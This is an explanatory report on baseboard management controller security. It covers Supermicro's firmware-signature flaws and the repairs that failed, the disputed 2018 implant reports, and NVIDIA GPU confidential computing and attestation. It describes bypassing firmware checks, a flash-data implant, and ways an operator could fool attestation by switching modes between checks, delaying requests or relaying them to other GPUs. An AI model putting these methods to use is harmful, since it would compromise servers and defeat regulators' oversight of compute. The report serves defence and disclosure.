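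Supermicro published these fixes on 16 September 2025, and Binarly reported both gaps on 16 October. Supermicro confirmed the gaps eight days later and disclosed them in mid-January 2026.

Each failed repair blocked the file layout that Binarly or NVIDIA had used in the previous altered file, but none made the BMC check that it had hashed everything it would run. Ivanov blames weak planning and testing for a process that took more than a year and three rounds of patches. Supermicro would probably have found at least some of the gaps if it had tried to defeat each repair before releasing it, since Binarly found the last two in only a month.

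### Why the root of trust didn't stop the altered kernel

Supermicro advertises a hardware root of trust on the X13 board, which should catch altered firmware when the BMC starts even if the update check missed it. In a complete chain of trust, the hardware checks the bootloader, the bootloader checks the kernel, and the kernel or another component checks the file system. Ivanov found that the chain on this board stopped at the bootloader, so nothing checked the kernel at start-up.

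Binarly had left the bootloader unchanged, so it passed the hardware's check. The bootloader then loaded the altered kernel without checking the kernel's signature. In the later attack on the September fix, the altered kernel ran whether the root of trust was on or off.

The update check was therefore the kernel's main protection. Anyone who got past it could install an altered kernel that would keep running after every restart. Ivanov's account of the January 2026 repair describes only changes to the update check, and no new check of the kernel at start-up.

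The X12STL-F had a sound update check but no working root of trust. Its ASPEED AST2600 chip supports the feature, but Supermicro hadn't enabled it for that product. Binarly used a hardware programmer to write its own firmware directly to the flash chip, and the BMC ran it. This takes physical access, which an operator has. Another board had a root of trust that covered only the first stage, and its update check didn't work.

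Binarly and Supermicro had already disagreed about the root of trust. Binarly had reported that some boards used test keys to check parts of the firmware at start-up. Developers use test keys while building a product and may not protect the secret half well. Supermicro replied that additional logic authenticated the firmware with its production keys. After the September findings, Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, told The Hacker News that this reply was inaccurate.

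The experiment showed that the production keys didn't protect the kernel, because an altered kernel passed the update check and then ran. It didn't test whether the X13 board's hardware would accept an altered bootloader.

### The January 2026 repair

On the X12 board, the BMC must now hash the same table that it reads. The table's own entry must give the table's exact position and full size, and must be marked as signed. An attacker who changes the table therefore changes the hash, and the signature no longer matches. Supermicro also brought back the restrictions on where other regions can be.

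On the X13 board, the table can now list regions at only two positions, the start of the file and the place where the signature is stored. So an attacker can no longer direct the BMC to a copy of the genuine kernel in unused space. The file is also limited to 64 MB, which leaves no room for a second copy beyond the normal firmware.

Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that Supermicro had fixed the flaws, and that the X12 repair also blocked any other attack based on rearranging regions. Binarly had defeated the previous repairs and had reason to look for another gap, so its approval is some evidence that the new repairs work. But Ivanov describes the code for only two boards, while Supermicro lists about 40 products affected by the X12 flaw and more than 80 by the X13 flaw. Many of these products share the same fixed version number as the boards Binarly reviewed, which suggests that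 they have the same code.

The affected products include the H13DSG-OM, a board that Supermicro associates with AMD's MI300X AI accelerator in its Security Center, so the problem extended beyond ordinary servers.

### Going back to older BMC firmware

For most of this period, an administrator could also undo a fix by installing older firmware. In September 2025, Ivanov reported that the X13 board accepted a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that, after the September fix, the board still accepted version 01.03.47, which had the original flaw. Because that version was genuinely signed, an attacker could have installed it on a fully patched BMC, then used the old flaw to install altered firmware.

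Supermicro lists "Anti-rollback" among the security features of its X12, X13 and X14 generations, but notes that some features don't apply to every product. The X13 board evidently lacked effective rollback protection when Binarly tested it.

The January 2026 repair blocks these downgrades, but only because older files are laid out differently. Earlier X12 firmware, for example, has its kernel at a position that the new check rejects. Supermicro moved the kernel in the new version so that the new file would pass. This move may also be why some boards need a transition version before the repair.

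A rule about layout is weaker than a rollback counter. If Supermicro found a flaw in the January 2026 firmware and fixed it in a later version with the same layout, the rule wouldn't stop an administrator from reinstalling the January version.

### Binarly's two remaining concerns

Supermicro still signs new firmware with the same private key. Every older version, including those with known flaws, therefore has a signature that the BMC would accept, and only the layout rule keeps it out. If Supermicro changed the key and removed the old public key from its BMCs, the BMCs would reject every older version whatever its layout. Ivanov recommends changing the key. Matrosov also advises using a different key for each product line, because the theft of a shared key would affect every product that uses it.

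The other concern is that Supermicro put the X13 board's new rules in a software library in the BMC's ordinary Linux system, whereas the old check ran in OP-TEE. Someone with full control of the Linux system could bypass the new rules, leaving only the OP-TEE code that Binarly had already defeated. Ivanov couldn't see why Supermicro hadn't put the new rules in OP-TEE as well.

A BMC administrator can't normally run programs on the BMC, so would need another flaw to get that control.

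Supermicro disclosed a possible candidate in June 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3820* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of the BMC that sends email alerts. An administrator can put specially chosen characters into the email settings, and the BMC runs them as commands. Supermicro warns that the flaw could permanently compromise the controller. It credits the discovery to Hoang Bui and the red team at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs.

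Supermicro's list of products with the email flaw doesn't include the X13SEM-F, but it does include more than a dozen products that also had the X13 signature flaw, such as the H14DSG-OM and several X14 boards. If these products also apply their new signature rules in Linux, and the injected commands run with full privileges, an administrator could use the email flaw to bypass the January repair. Nobody has reported doing this, and Supermicro has released updates for the email flaw.

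In July, Supermicro disclosed another flaw that lets a logged-in user run code, this time in a command-line service on two X14 boards. Neither the June nor the July flaw is in the signature check.

### How administrator access lowers the score

Supermicro rates all four of the later signature flaws 7.2 out of 10 for severity, which is high but not critical. The Hacker News had reported lower scores for the two September flaws, 6.6 and 6.4. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record for one of the four, lists the ratings behind the 7.2. An attacker can use the flaw over a network, without special conditions or help from a victim, and can completely compromise the BMC's secrecy, integrity and availability. Only the privileges rating lowers the score much, because the attacker must already be an administrator.

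The score comes from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which adds a number for the damage to a number for how easy the attack is. With these ratings, the damage is worth 5.87 points, and the formula becomes

score = 5.87 + 4.57 × *p*,

rounded up to one decimal place. The factor *p* depends on the access that the attacker needs first.

| Access needed first | *p* | Score |
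|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 9.8, critical |
| An ordinary account | 0.62 | 8.8, high |
| An administrator account | 0.27 | 7.2, high |

The need for administrator access therefore lowers the score by 2.6 points. Lutra Security's *Supermicro SMASH service contain an Arbitrary code execution issue* (2026) lists the same ratings for the July flaw, except that an ordinary account is enough, and gives a score of 8.8.

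Supermicro also treats the damage as confined to the BMC in its ratings, although Binarly warns that an attacker could go on to control the host. Counting control of the host as a boundary crossing would raise the score to 9.1. According to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), CISA scored the last X13 flaw at 8.4 by assuming that the attacker needs local access to the machine but no privileges.

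The deduction makes sense for a company worried about intruders, because an intruder has to become an administrator before using the flaw. They could do that in several ways, such as by using the factory passwords that Lava recovered. Binarly adds that administrator access to the host is enough, and that an attacker could trick an honest administrator into installing an altered file. As with the HMC flaws, the deduction is misleading when the attacker is the operator.

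Binarly advises administrators to download firmware only from Supermicro and compare its hash with the published one. This would help keep an honest administrator from being tricked into installing altered firmware, but it would not stop an administrator who wants to install it.

### Supermicro's position on exploitation

Supermicro has acknowledged all five flaws, credited the researchers and released fixes. In each advisory, it says it isn't aware of any malicious use. CISA's assessments of CVE-2025-6198 and CVE-2025-12007 also record no exploitation.

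This is weak evidence that nobody has used these flaws. Altered BMC firmware can hide itself, as iLOBleed did on HPE's servers, and an operator who altered their own BMC would have no reason to tell Supermicro. Binarly has published sample files that demonstrate the four flaws it found, so an attacker who finds an unpatched board has a working example to start from.

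## What did the 2018 reports of Supermicro hardware implants establish?

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in "The Big Hack" that Chinese spies had got factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro's motherboards. Such an implant could survive a firmware update and even a new flash chip. Eight years later, nobody has publicly shown one of these chips. Researchers have since demonstrated that such an implant can work, but that doesn't settle whether the operation took place.

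### What Bloomberg alleged

The reporters, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, blamed a unit of China's People's Liberation Army. *The China SuperMicro Hack* (Weaver, 2018) summarised their account the same day. They reported that Chinese intelligence had bribed, threatened or coaxed at least four subcontractors' factories in China into adding a chip about the size of a grain of rice to the board's design. The chip reportedly put a backdoor into the BMC, which then contacted a server under Chinese control. Whoever ran that server could use the BMC to take over the host, or wait for a more valuable machine to connect.

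*Modchips of the State* (2018), by the security researcher Trammell Hudson, quotes more details from Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg said the chips looked like signal conditioning couplers, an ordinary component. In one case they were thin enough to fit between the layers of the circuit board, according to one person who had seen pictures. Bloomberg put the number of affected companies at almost 30, including a major bank, government contractors and Apple. It reported that Amazon found the chips while considering whether to buy Elemental, a video technology company, and that Apple found them in the summer of 2015.

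Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous people, including six current and former national security officials, three senior insiders at Apple and two people inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It wrote that the 17 had confirmed the manipulation of hardware "and other elements of the attacks", which leaves open how many of them had seen a chip.

### The denials

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report on the day it appeared. The table lists the main allegations beside the replies in Apple (2018), AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* and Supermicro (2018).

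| Allegation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Apple found malicious chips in 2015 and told the FBI | Apple never found any and never contacted the FBI about such an incident |
| Amazon learned of altered boards at Elemental before buying it | The only outside security review Amazon commissioned found no altered hardware |
| Amazon then found the chips in a Beijing data centre and sold the site to be rid of them | Amazon found none, and its Chinese partner had owned the site from the start |
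| Supermicro sold boards with malicious chips | Supermicro never found any, and no customer reported any |

These denials were unusually specific, although companies have obvious reasons to deny a breach. Apple also said it was under no gag order, which rules out the simplest explanation for a false denial. It repeated its position in a letter to Congress, where a deliberate lie would have carried serious legal risk. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in a laboratory and concluded that the infection was accidental.

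The British and American governments backed the companies within two days. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as saying they had "no reason to doubt" the companies. Neither agency claimed to have inspected any boards, so their statements were weaker than a finding that nothing had happened. Senior officials later made stronger statements. Supermicro (2021) quotes the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence as each saying they had no evidence for the story, and the NSA as calling itself "befuddled". Business Insider reported that Rob Joyce, an NSA official, hadn't seen any supporting evidence either.

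Bloomberg stood by its story in a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), saying it was confident in its reporting and sources and had published the three companies' denials in full. That October it also published a second report, about a telecommunications company, in which a named security executive, Yossi Appleboum, described finding an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server. Appleboum gave Bloomberg documents, but the public has not seen them or the device. Hudson warns, without mentioning this case, that network connectors normally contain small transformers, which people have mistaken for implants.

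### A named expert's doubts

Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, was one of the few people Bloomberg named in the first story. He had explained to Robertson how implants work in general but knew nothing about this case. A few days after publication, he appeared on *Risky Business*, a security podcast, and Gruber (2018) transcribed part of the interview. FitzPatrick said that the technical details seemed to come from his own conversations with the reporter. He was surprised that the anonymous sources had apparently confirmed everything he had described, and said that "either I have excellent foresight or something else is going on."

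This weakens one of the better arguments for the story, which is that Bloomberg's illustration put the chip in a plausible place. It showed the chip on an unused mounting spot between the BMC and its flash memory. Hudson would have chosen the same place, and took this as a sign that someone with technical knowledge had reviewed the article. But FitzPatrick's website, Securing Hardware, reproduces advice he wrote in September 2017 after looking at a photograph of a server motherboard. He suggested intercepting data from the flash chip, and pointed out an empty spot where an implant would be less conspicuous. If that advice reached Bloomberg, FitzPatrick's expertise could explain the chip's placement in the illustration, whether or not a real implant existed.

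FitzPatrick also thought the operation made little sense, because altering firmware would give spies the same access at far lower cost and leave no physical object behind. The China Project's *Experts doubt Chinese chip-hacking story* quotes him calling the approach "not scalable". On his website, though, he was confident that there was "some truth" in the report, and equally confident that details had been garbled as they passed between people who didn't understand hardware.

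### The audit

Supermicro commissioned an outside investigation and announced the result on 11 December 2018. The company told customers in a letter (2018) that the investigators had found no malicious hardware in a representative sample, which included the type of board shown in the article, boards bought by the companies it named, and more recent products. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, cited a person familiar with the work who said that Nardello & Co. had carried out the investigation. According to this person, the firm had also examined software and design files, and had found no unauthorised components or outgoing signals.

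Supermicro paid for the audit, and its letter doesn't give the size of the sample. If a fraction *f* of boards had an implant, the chance of a random sample of *n* boards missing every one would be

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one board in 100 were altered, a sample of 100 boards would miss every altered board 37 percent of the time, and if one in 1,000 were altered, 90 percent of the time. The audit is therefore good evidence against implants on most boards of a given model, but poor evidence against implants on a few boards meant for particular customers. The check of the design files helps more, because Bloomberg had described a change to the design, but a factory could have altered its own copy of those files.

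### "The Long Hack"

In February 2021, the same two reporters published a sequel called "The Long Hack". Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, quotes its central claim that the US government had been investigating Chinese exploitation of Supermicro's products for much of the past decade. Bloomberg attributed this claim to 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. Five of them described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012 and used secret surveillance warrants to monitor a small group of Supermicro workers.

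The sequel also described earlier incidents, two of which the trade publication DCD summarises. In 2010, the Department of Defense allegedly found thousands of its servers sending network data to China, and Intel allegedly had a similar problem in 2014. DCD attributes the first incident to secret chips, but Bloomberg had described code hidden in the chips that start the machine, which would be altered firmware, not an added component. The Intel case involved malware from a supplier's update website. Even if Bloomberg described both incidents correctly, neither would confirm the 2018 account of extra chips attached to BMCs.

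Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, gave the strongest new testimony about implants. He said US Air Force officials had briefed him on chips added to Supermicro boards, because they didn't want his company to use such equipment in a bid for Air Force work. He recalled that the chip had been part of the board's design rather than soldered on afterwards. Quinn spoke on the record, unlike any of Bloomberg's sources for the Apple and Amazon claims. But he was repeating what officials had told him, and he didn't claim to have examined a chip.

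In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that if anyone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph would already have appeared. In 2021, after reading the sequel, he wrote that he seemed to have been wrong. He added in the comments below that post that he knew independently that the Department of Defense took the threat seriously and was funding research on defences. That shows official concern about implants in general, but the department could have such concerns without ever having found one on a Supermicro board.

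Hackett (2021) was less impressed, noting in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* that the sequel did nothing to advance Bloomberg's claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned the two companies only to say that they had called for a retraction. He quotes Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas, who objected that the refutations were too blunt and numerous for a story resting on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Supermicro called the report a mishmash of old and inaccurate allegations and said that no government agency had ever contacted it about such investigations, though it acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question that it couldn't verify. The NSA told Bloomberg that it couldn't confirm the incident had ever occurred.

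### What has emerged since

No public evidence since 2021 appears to have confirmed the implants. In 2026, *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe involving its AI servers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a Taiwanese court had detained two Supermicro employees and an executive of another firm as prosecutors investigated alleged smuggling of NVIDIA-equipped servers to China. That November, *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew about illicit China sales* (Morales, 2026) described a civil suit over similar allegations. Neither case supports a claim that someone tampered with the servers.

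Bloomberg has never publicly shown an altered board or one of the chips, even in a photograph or X-ray, although one of its sources had reportedly seen pictures. It also has not released an investigator's report, a recording of the suspicious network traffic or a copy of the malicious code. No named person appears to have publicly claimed to have examined one of the alleged BMC implants.

Bloomberg hasn't retracted either story. The reporters spent at least a year on the first, and sources in a secret investigation may have been unable to hand over documents. So many sources would be hard to explain if nothing had happened. But several people can repeat the same mistaken briefing, and they could easily mistake an account of malicious firmware stored in a chip for an account of a malicious chip. On the public evidence, the claims about Apple and Amazon are probably wrong. A smaller operation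 against other targets remains possible but unproven.

### Could such an implant work?

Hudson set out to test this and presented a working implant at a hacker conference in Germany in December 2018. When a BMC powers up, it reads its firmware from a separate flash chip over a few wires. On the Supermicro board Hudson studied, the wire carrying data to the BMC passes through a tiny resistor. He designed the implant to replace that resistor and alter the data passing through it.

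An ordinary chip on these wires has six connections, but an implant in place of the resistor has only part of one. It has no power supply, so it has to draw energy from the data signal. It receives neither a clock signal nor the flash address the BMC has requested, so it has to derive both from the passing data. It can only interrupt the wire, which can change a 1 to a 0 but not a 0 to a 1.

Because of this last limit, the implant can't change the letter A (stored as 01000001) into B (01000010), which would require turning a zero into a one. But it can write any letter in blank flash memory, which contains only ones. Hudson therefore ignored the bootloader and the kernel, which mix ones and zeros, and used the blank space in the area where the BMC keeps its settings. There his implant inserted what looked like a newer version of a settings file. Supermicro's firmware ran that file as a program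 at startup, so the BMC ran Hudson's code.

Hudson's code only displayed a message, but it could have done anything the BMC can do. The implant worked about half the time on an emulated BMC, but only about once in 80 attempts on real hardware. At that rate, a BMC would have to restart about 55 times for the implant to have an even chance of working at least once, and many servers restart only a few times a year. The prototype was also larger than the resistor. Hudson blames his own limited skill in electronics and thinks both problems can be solved, since a resistor of that size has room for a simple processor. It is reasonable to expect that a state with its own chip designers could solve them, but Hudson hasn't demonstrated a solution.

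The attack would have been easier with Bloomberg's chip, which had six pins in the magazine's illustration. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, Theo Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, calculates that six pins are enough for power and the four wires of a basic flash connection. He adds that the implant wouldn't need to contain much code, because it might change only a few instructions so that the BMC fetched the rest of the malicious firmware over the network.

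Supermicro had argued that an outsider couldn't build a working implant without its secret board designs. Hudson refuted this with a prototype that required little more than the flash chip's published data sheet. He also cites leaked NSA documents describing GODSURGE, an implant for Dell servers that gave access to the main processor, so at least one government had already built such hardware.

The report that chips were hidden between the layers of the board is harder to believe. Hudson visited a circuit-board factory in China and found that workers don't normally install components at the stage when they press the layers together. To hide a chip there, someone would have had to bring in extra equipment and then get the board past the electrical tests that follow.

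### Would anyone have noticed?

An owner who suspected Hudson's implant would have trouble finding it. Removing the flash chip and reading its contents would show only genuine firmware, because the implant changes the data after it leaves the chip. Replacing the flash chip wouldn't remove the implant. An investigator could observe the altered data only by measuring the signal at the BMC's pins, which are underneath the package. An X-ray could show that a supposed resistor contained a processor, but only if someone thought to check that component.

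An investigator could also raise a false alarm. Hudson describes how another researcher, Sophia D'Antoine, took apart a Supermicro board after the story appeared. She found components that didn't match the printed markings, and one mounted on a test point. An X-ray showed that the suspicious part was a harmless inductor. Supermicro leaves spare mounting spots on its boards for different versions, so an outsider can't easily tell which parts belong there.

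The implants would have been easier to detect through network traffic, since Bloomberg's report said they contacted a server in China. Many companies keep BMCs on networks with no route to the internet, where a firewall that logged the failed connections would have revealed the implants. Apple told Congress that it had found no such traffic. A more careful attacker could hide the data in the host's ordinary traffic, but Bloomberg didn't describe that method.

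The continuing lack of a specimen is more significant because of the alleged operation's scale. Suppose each of 30 affected companies had a one-in-ten chance of leaking a chip or photograph over eight years. If the companies acted independently, the chance of no leak would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The chance could be higher, because the government might have asked all of them to stay quiet, and a company that never found its implant would have nothing to leak. But thousands of boards would also have passed through repair shops and the second-hand market. In 2018, Weaver expected independent confirmation within a few weeks, because a single company could provide it by sending one server to a security firm. A comment rejecting Bloomberg's reporting appeared under Schneier's 2021 post, signed with Weaver's name.

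This argument is weak when applied to a small operation, because an implant on ten servers could easily stay secret. Factories make boards in large numbers and often don't know who will receive them, so a factory implant tends to spread beyond its target. Hudson points out that the NSA avoided this problem by intercepting individual shipments, adding its devices and resealing the boxes.

### What the implant would meet on a current board

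Hudson worked on a Supermicro board that is now several generations old. Supermicro's current boards have signed BMC firmware and, in many cases, a hardware root of trust. How much this helps depends on which chip checks the firmware. If the BMC chip checks the bootloader as it arrives, it checks the altered data and will reject it. A separate security chip that reads the flash before the BMC starts may read only the genuine data, because the implant can wait and alter what the BMC reads later.

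The signature check also has to cover everything the BMC will run. On the X13 board Binarly tested, it did not extend past the bootloader, so if an implant changed the kernel in transit, no signature check at start-up would detect it. An implant that can only turn ones into zeros would struggle to make such a change, but one with a full set of connections might not.

Hudson's own method avoids signature checks by using the BMC's settings, which the maker can't sign in advance because the BMC has to be able to change them. Firmware that never runs a settings file as a program would block this method. Even that might not be enough, because on another manufacturer's server Hudson found a debugging connection that gave full control of the BMC without a password. An implant attached there wouldn't need to alter the flash data. Makers can disable such connections before they sell a board. No one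 appears to have published a test of a flash implant on a board with the AST2600, so how well these defences work together is unknown.

A spy with access to the factory could also install altered BMC firmware instead of adding hardware. One reason to prefer an implant, according to Markettos, is that buyers often update the firmware on a new server, which would erase the altered version. But altered firmware can survive updates too, as iLOBleed did.

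## Can a GPU protect itself from a hostile management controller?

Altered firmware or an implant can stay hidden in a BMC, so a server's owner or tenant can rarely be sure that the BMC is clean. That certainty matters less if the GPU treats the BMC as hostile from the start. NVIDIA's H100 does this in confidential computing mode, which shields a tenant's code and data from the machine's owner. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) described the design in July 2023, when NVIDIA offered the mode only as an early release and warned that it might not yet support everything in the paper.

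### What the GPU closes to the BMC

Nertney calls the BMC's side route to the GPU "extremely powerful". Normally, a technician logged in to the BMC can even read the GPUs' performance counters. These record how heavily a program uses different parts of the chip, which can reveal something about what it is doing.

In confidential computing mode, the H100 blocks any management path that might reach a tenant's data. The BMC gets only anonymous information about what Nertney calls "card health". The GPU also turns off its performance counters and JTAG, a connection engineers use to debug chips.

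Nertney doesn't list the readings that remain. They probably include temperature, which the BMC needs to control the fans, and may include power. Both change with the workload, so a hostile BMC could still learn roughly what kind of work the GPU is doing.

The design isn't meant to prevent denial of service. A BMC can still cut the power, and no software on the GPU can stop it. But Nertney points out that the keys protecting the tenant's data are temporary, and that the GPU loses them when it resets. The tenant loses any unsaved work, but the attacker can't read it.

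### Switching the mode off

An administrator can turn confidential computing mode on or off with a command from the host or the BMC. The GPU erases the tenant's data before the mode changes, so a hostile BMC cannot expose that data by turning the mode off.

The command only changes a stored setting, which takes effect at the GPU's next reset. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory against outside access while its firmware wipes the memory and the chip's internal registers. The GPU becomes available in the new mode only after the wipe. This also blocks cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what is left in its memory.

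Suppose a BMC turns off a GPU's confidential computing mode while a tenant is training a model, then forces a reset. The GPU loses its copies of the session keys it shared with the tenant's virtual machine to encrypt their messages. The tenant's next message fails, and the driver has to set up a new session. If the tenant then asks for a new attestation report, the GPU can't show that it is in confidential computing mode. The reset destroys the tenant's work without revealing any of it to the BMC.

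An attacker could be less conspicuous by changing the mode before the tenant arrives. NVIDIA's third mode, devtools, is meant for developers. It keeps the encryption but makes the performance counters available again. In the full mode, the driver refuses all work until the user or NVIDIA's attestation software sets a "ready" flag. The August 2025 release notes list as a known issue that this flag is already set in devtools mode (NVIDIA, 2025). A tenant could therefore start work without noticing that the counters were exposed, unless they ran attestation, which fails in devtools mode.

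A verifier with no work running on the GPU, such as a regulator, has a harder task because an attestation report shows only the GPU's current state. If a regulator required the mode and checked it every midnight, an operator could switch it off at 00:10, run other work until 23:40 and switch it back on, and every report would pass. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". A single check can be enough for a tenant, because a reset would break the session that the tenant had checked. A regulator has no such session and would need repeated checks at times the operator couldn't predict.

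### The attestation exchange

Attestation on the H100 depends on two private keys. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy. The GPU derives the second key, the attestation key, at each full reset by combining a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware or some settings. The attestation key therefore changes whenever the measured firmware changes.

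According to Gu and colleagues, five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. Two are for the attestation key and the GPU's identity key, which signs the attestation key's certificate. The other three are NVIDIA's certificates for provisioning, the GPU model and the company itself. The verifier gets these three from the NVIDIA driver in the tenant's virtual machine. An attacker might have altered that driver, so the verifier replaces the company certificate with its own trusted copy.

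The exchange then works as follows.

1. The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with 64 measurement records and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The verifier checks each certificate in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked.
4. The verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
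5. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions in the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions, and compares them with the measurements.
6. If everything matches, the user can set the "ready" flag and send work to the GPU.

If an attacker has saved *m* old reports, the chance that one of them contains a new 128-bit nonce is about *m*/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ for a billion reports.

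Genuine old firmware would match NVIDIA's reference values for its version, so the verifier can catch a rollback only if it also sets a minimum version or NVIDIA revokes the old reference values.

Nertney expects most users to leave these checks to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. The service can also apply a policy that accepts some mismatched measurements when the machine's owner knows why they don't match. Anyone relying on a pass from the service therefore needs to know who set the policy. A site without an internet connection can do the checks locally, but its list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

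### When the BMC carries the report

On Hopper, the tenant's virtual machine requests the attestation report through the driver, so the BMC isn't involved. This is changing as NVIDIA extends confidential computing to larger systems. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported one Blackwell B200 GPU per protected virtual machine. It now supports up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs together, with encrypted links between them. VentureBeat reports that confidential computing on the 2026 Vera Rubin NVL72 covers a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 host processors.

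In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) described how NVIDIA is also extending attestation to out-of-band use. This would let an operator check machines without running anything on their hosts, but the reports would pass through the management system.

NVIDIA already uses this arrangement on the switch tray of its GB200 racks, which holds NVSwitches rather than GPUs. External roots of trust on the tray sign measurements of the BMC's firmware, the host processor's boot firmware, the programmable logic and the two NVSwitches. A verifier logs in to the BMC over Redfish, sends a nonce, waits for the BMC to collect the signed measurements and downloads them. According to NVIDIA, the verifier can't see how the BMC collects them.

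The verifier doesn't need to trust the BMC to report the measurements correctly, because only the roots of trust have the signing keys. OpenBMC uses the same principle. *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) proposes software for a BMC to collect certificates and signed measurements from GPUs and other devices, and specifies that a device's private key should never leave its root of trust.

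A hostile BMC could still interfere with the exchange in several ways.

| What the BMC does | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|
| Blocks the request | No report |
| Delays the request | A valid report, but late |
| Returns an old report | A report with the wrong nonce |
| Changes a measurement | A report whose signature doesn't match |
| Signs a report with its own key | A report with no certificate chain to NVIDIA |
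| Forwards the request to another GPU | A valid report with the other GPU's identity |

If a hostile BMC changes a measurement, reuses an old report or signs with the wrong key, a verifier that does every check will reject the report. The BMC can hide the GPU's state by blocking the request, but the verifier can still detect that no report arrived. The cause might also be a failure of the BMC or its network, so the verifier needs a rule for missing reports.

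Delay is harder to handle. A correct nonce proves that the GPU signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, but the GPU's state may have changed in between. An operator running a job with confidential computing mode off could program the BMC to hold any incoming attestation request. The BMC would save the job, switch the mode on, reset the GPU and then pass on the request. The resulting report would be genuine. A deadline would prevent this if it were too short for the GPU to reset and restart, but honest operators' systems can be slow too. Intel warns that a nonce may expire while Intel's attestation service waits for NVIDIA's.

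A BMC can also request and save reports using its own nonces. These reports are useless if the verifier always supplies the nonce, but NVIDIA's switch tray has a second interface where supplying one is optional. If the verifier omits the nonce, the BMC generates one. A compromised BMC could then return a report it had saved before the attack, and the verifier would have no nonce of its own to compare. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, written for BlueField network processors, tells the client to generate a new nonce for every request.

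### A genuine report from the wrong GPU

A relay attack, which forwards the request to another GPU, doesn't require breaking any cryptography either. Suppose a regulator wants to check the eight GPUs in server A, which are training a model with confidential computing mode off. The server's BMC forwards each request to a single idle GPU in server B, which has the mode on. That GPU signs eight valid reports, each with the right nonce.

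The regulator can detect when one GPU answers for the others by keeping a list of the eight identity keys and requiring a report from each. But the operator could still move the GPUs to another building and relay the requests there. The reports would show that the eight listed GPUs exist and run approved firmware, but not that they are in server A.

Relaying poses less danger to a tenant's data. On the H100, the driver exchanges session keys with the GPU and retrieves the report in the same secure set-up. If the tenant completes the checks, only the GPU that took part in them can read the encrypted data, even if that GPU isn't in the expected server.

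The problem is larger for a rack, because the verifier needs evidence that dozens of GPUs, processors and switches belong to one system. NVIDIA's attestation software returns an overall result with separate claims for each device. Nertney and Gilson say one challenge NVIDIA has faced is binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution. In mid-2026, NVIDIA was still presenting this binding as a problem for the industry to solve.

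### What Gu and colleagues tested

Most of what is known about confidential computing mode comes from NVIDIA. The study by Gu and colleagues is the main independent check. The researchers assume an attacker who can use the BMC as well as the host, and who can move a GPU from one virtual machine to another. Like Nertney, they exclude denial of service and advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside.

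The researchers used a server with eight H100s and two AMD processors, and assigned one GPU to a protected virtual machine. The experiment most relevant to management access measured how much of the GPU the host could still see. A GPU's control registers are small storage locations that hold its settings and status. The host reads them through a 16-megabyte range of addresses. The researchers wrote a program that read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential computing mode off and then with it on.

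| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Turning the mode on reduced the number of locations that returned non-zero values from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the GPU hid more than 99 percent of the non-zero values that the host could previously read. The increase in zeros is less informative. Most of those addresses had returned errors before, so the host lost little when they began returning zeros.

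The purpose of the remaining 1,042 registers is mostly unknown, because NVIDIA doesn't publish a full description of them. Some are presumably needed to manage the GPU. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain what these registers do and why the host needs them. The scan only read from the registers, so it didn't test whether an attacker could still write to any of them.

The scan also ran on the host, not the BMC, so its results apply to a BMC that has taken over the host but not to the BMC's own connection to the GPU, which is a separate management bus. No one appears to have published a test of Nertney's claim that only card health remains available on that bus. A researcher could test it by running a similar scan from the BMC, with the mode off and then on.

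In other experiments, the researchers found weaknesses that an attacker in control of the host might use. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left exposed some of the information for managing the command queue. An attacker might alter this information to make the GPU skip or repeat commands. The signals confirming that the GPU had wiped memory a program released while the GPU was running were also unprotected. These signals don't concern the full wipe during a reset. The researchers didn't recover a tenant's data in any of these experiments, and they reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

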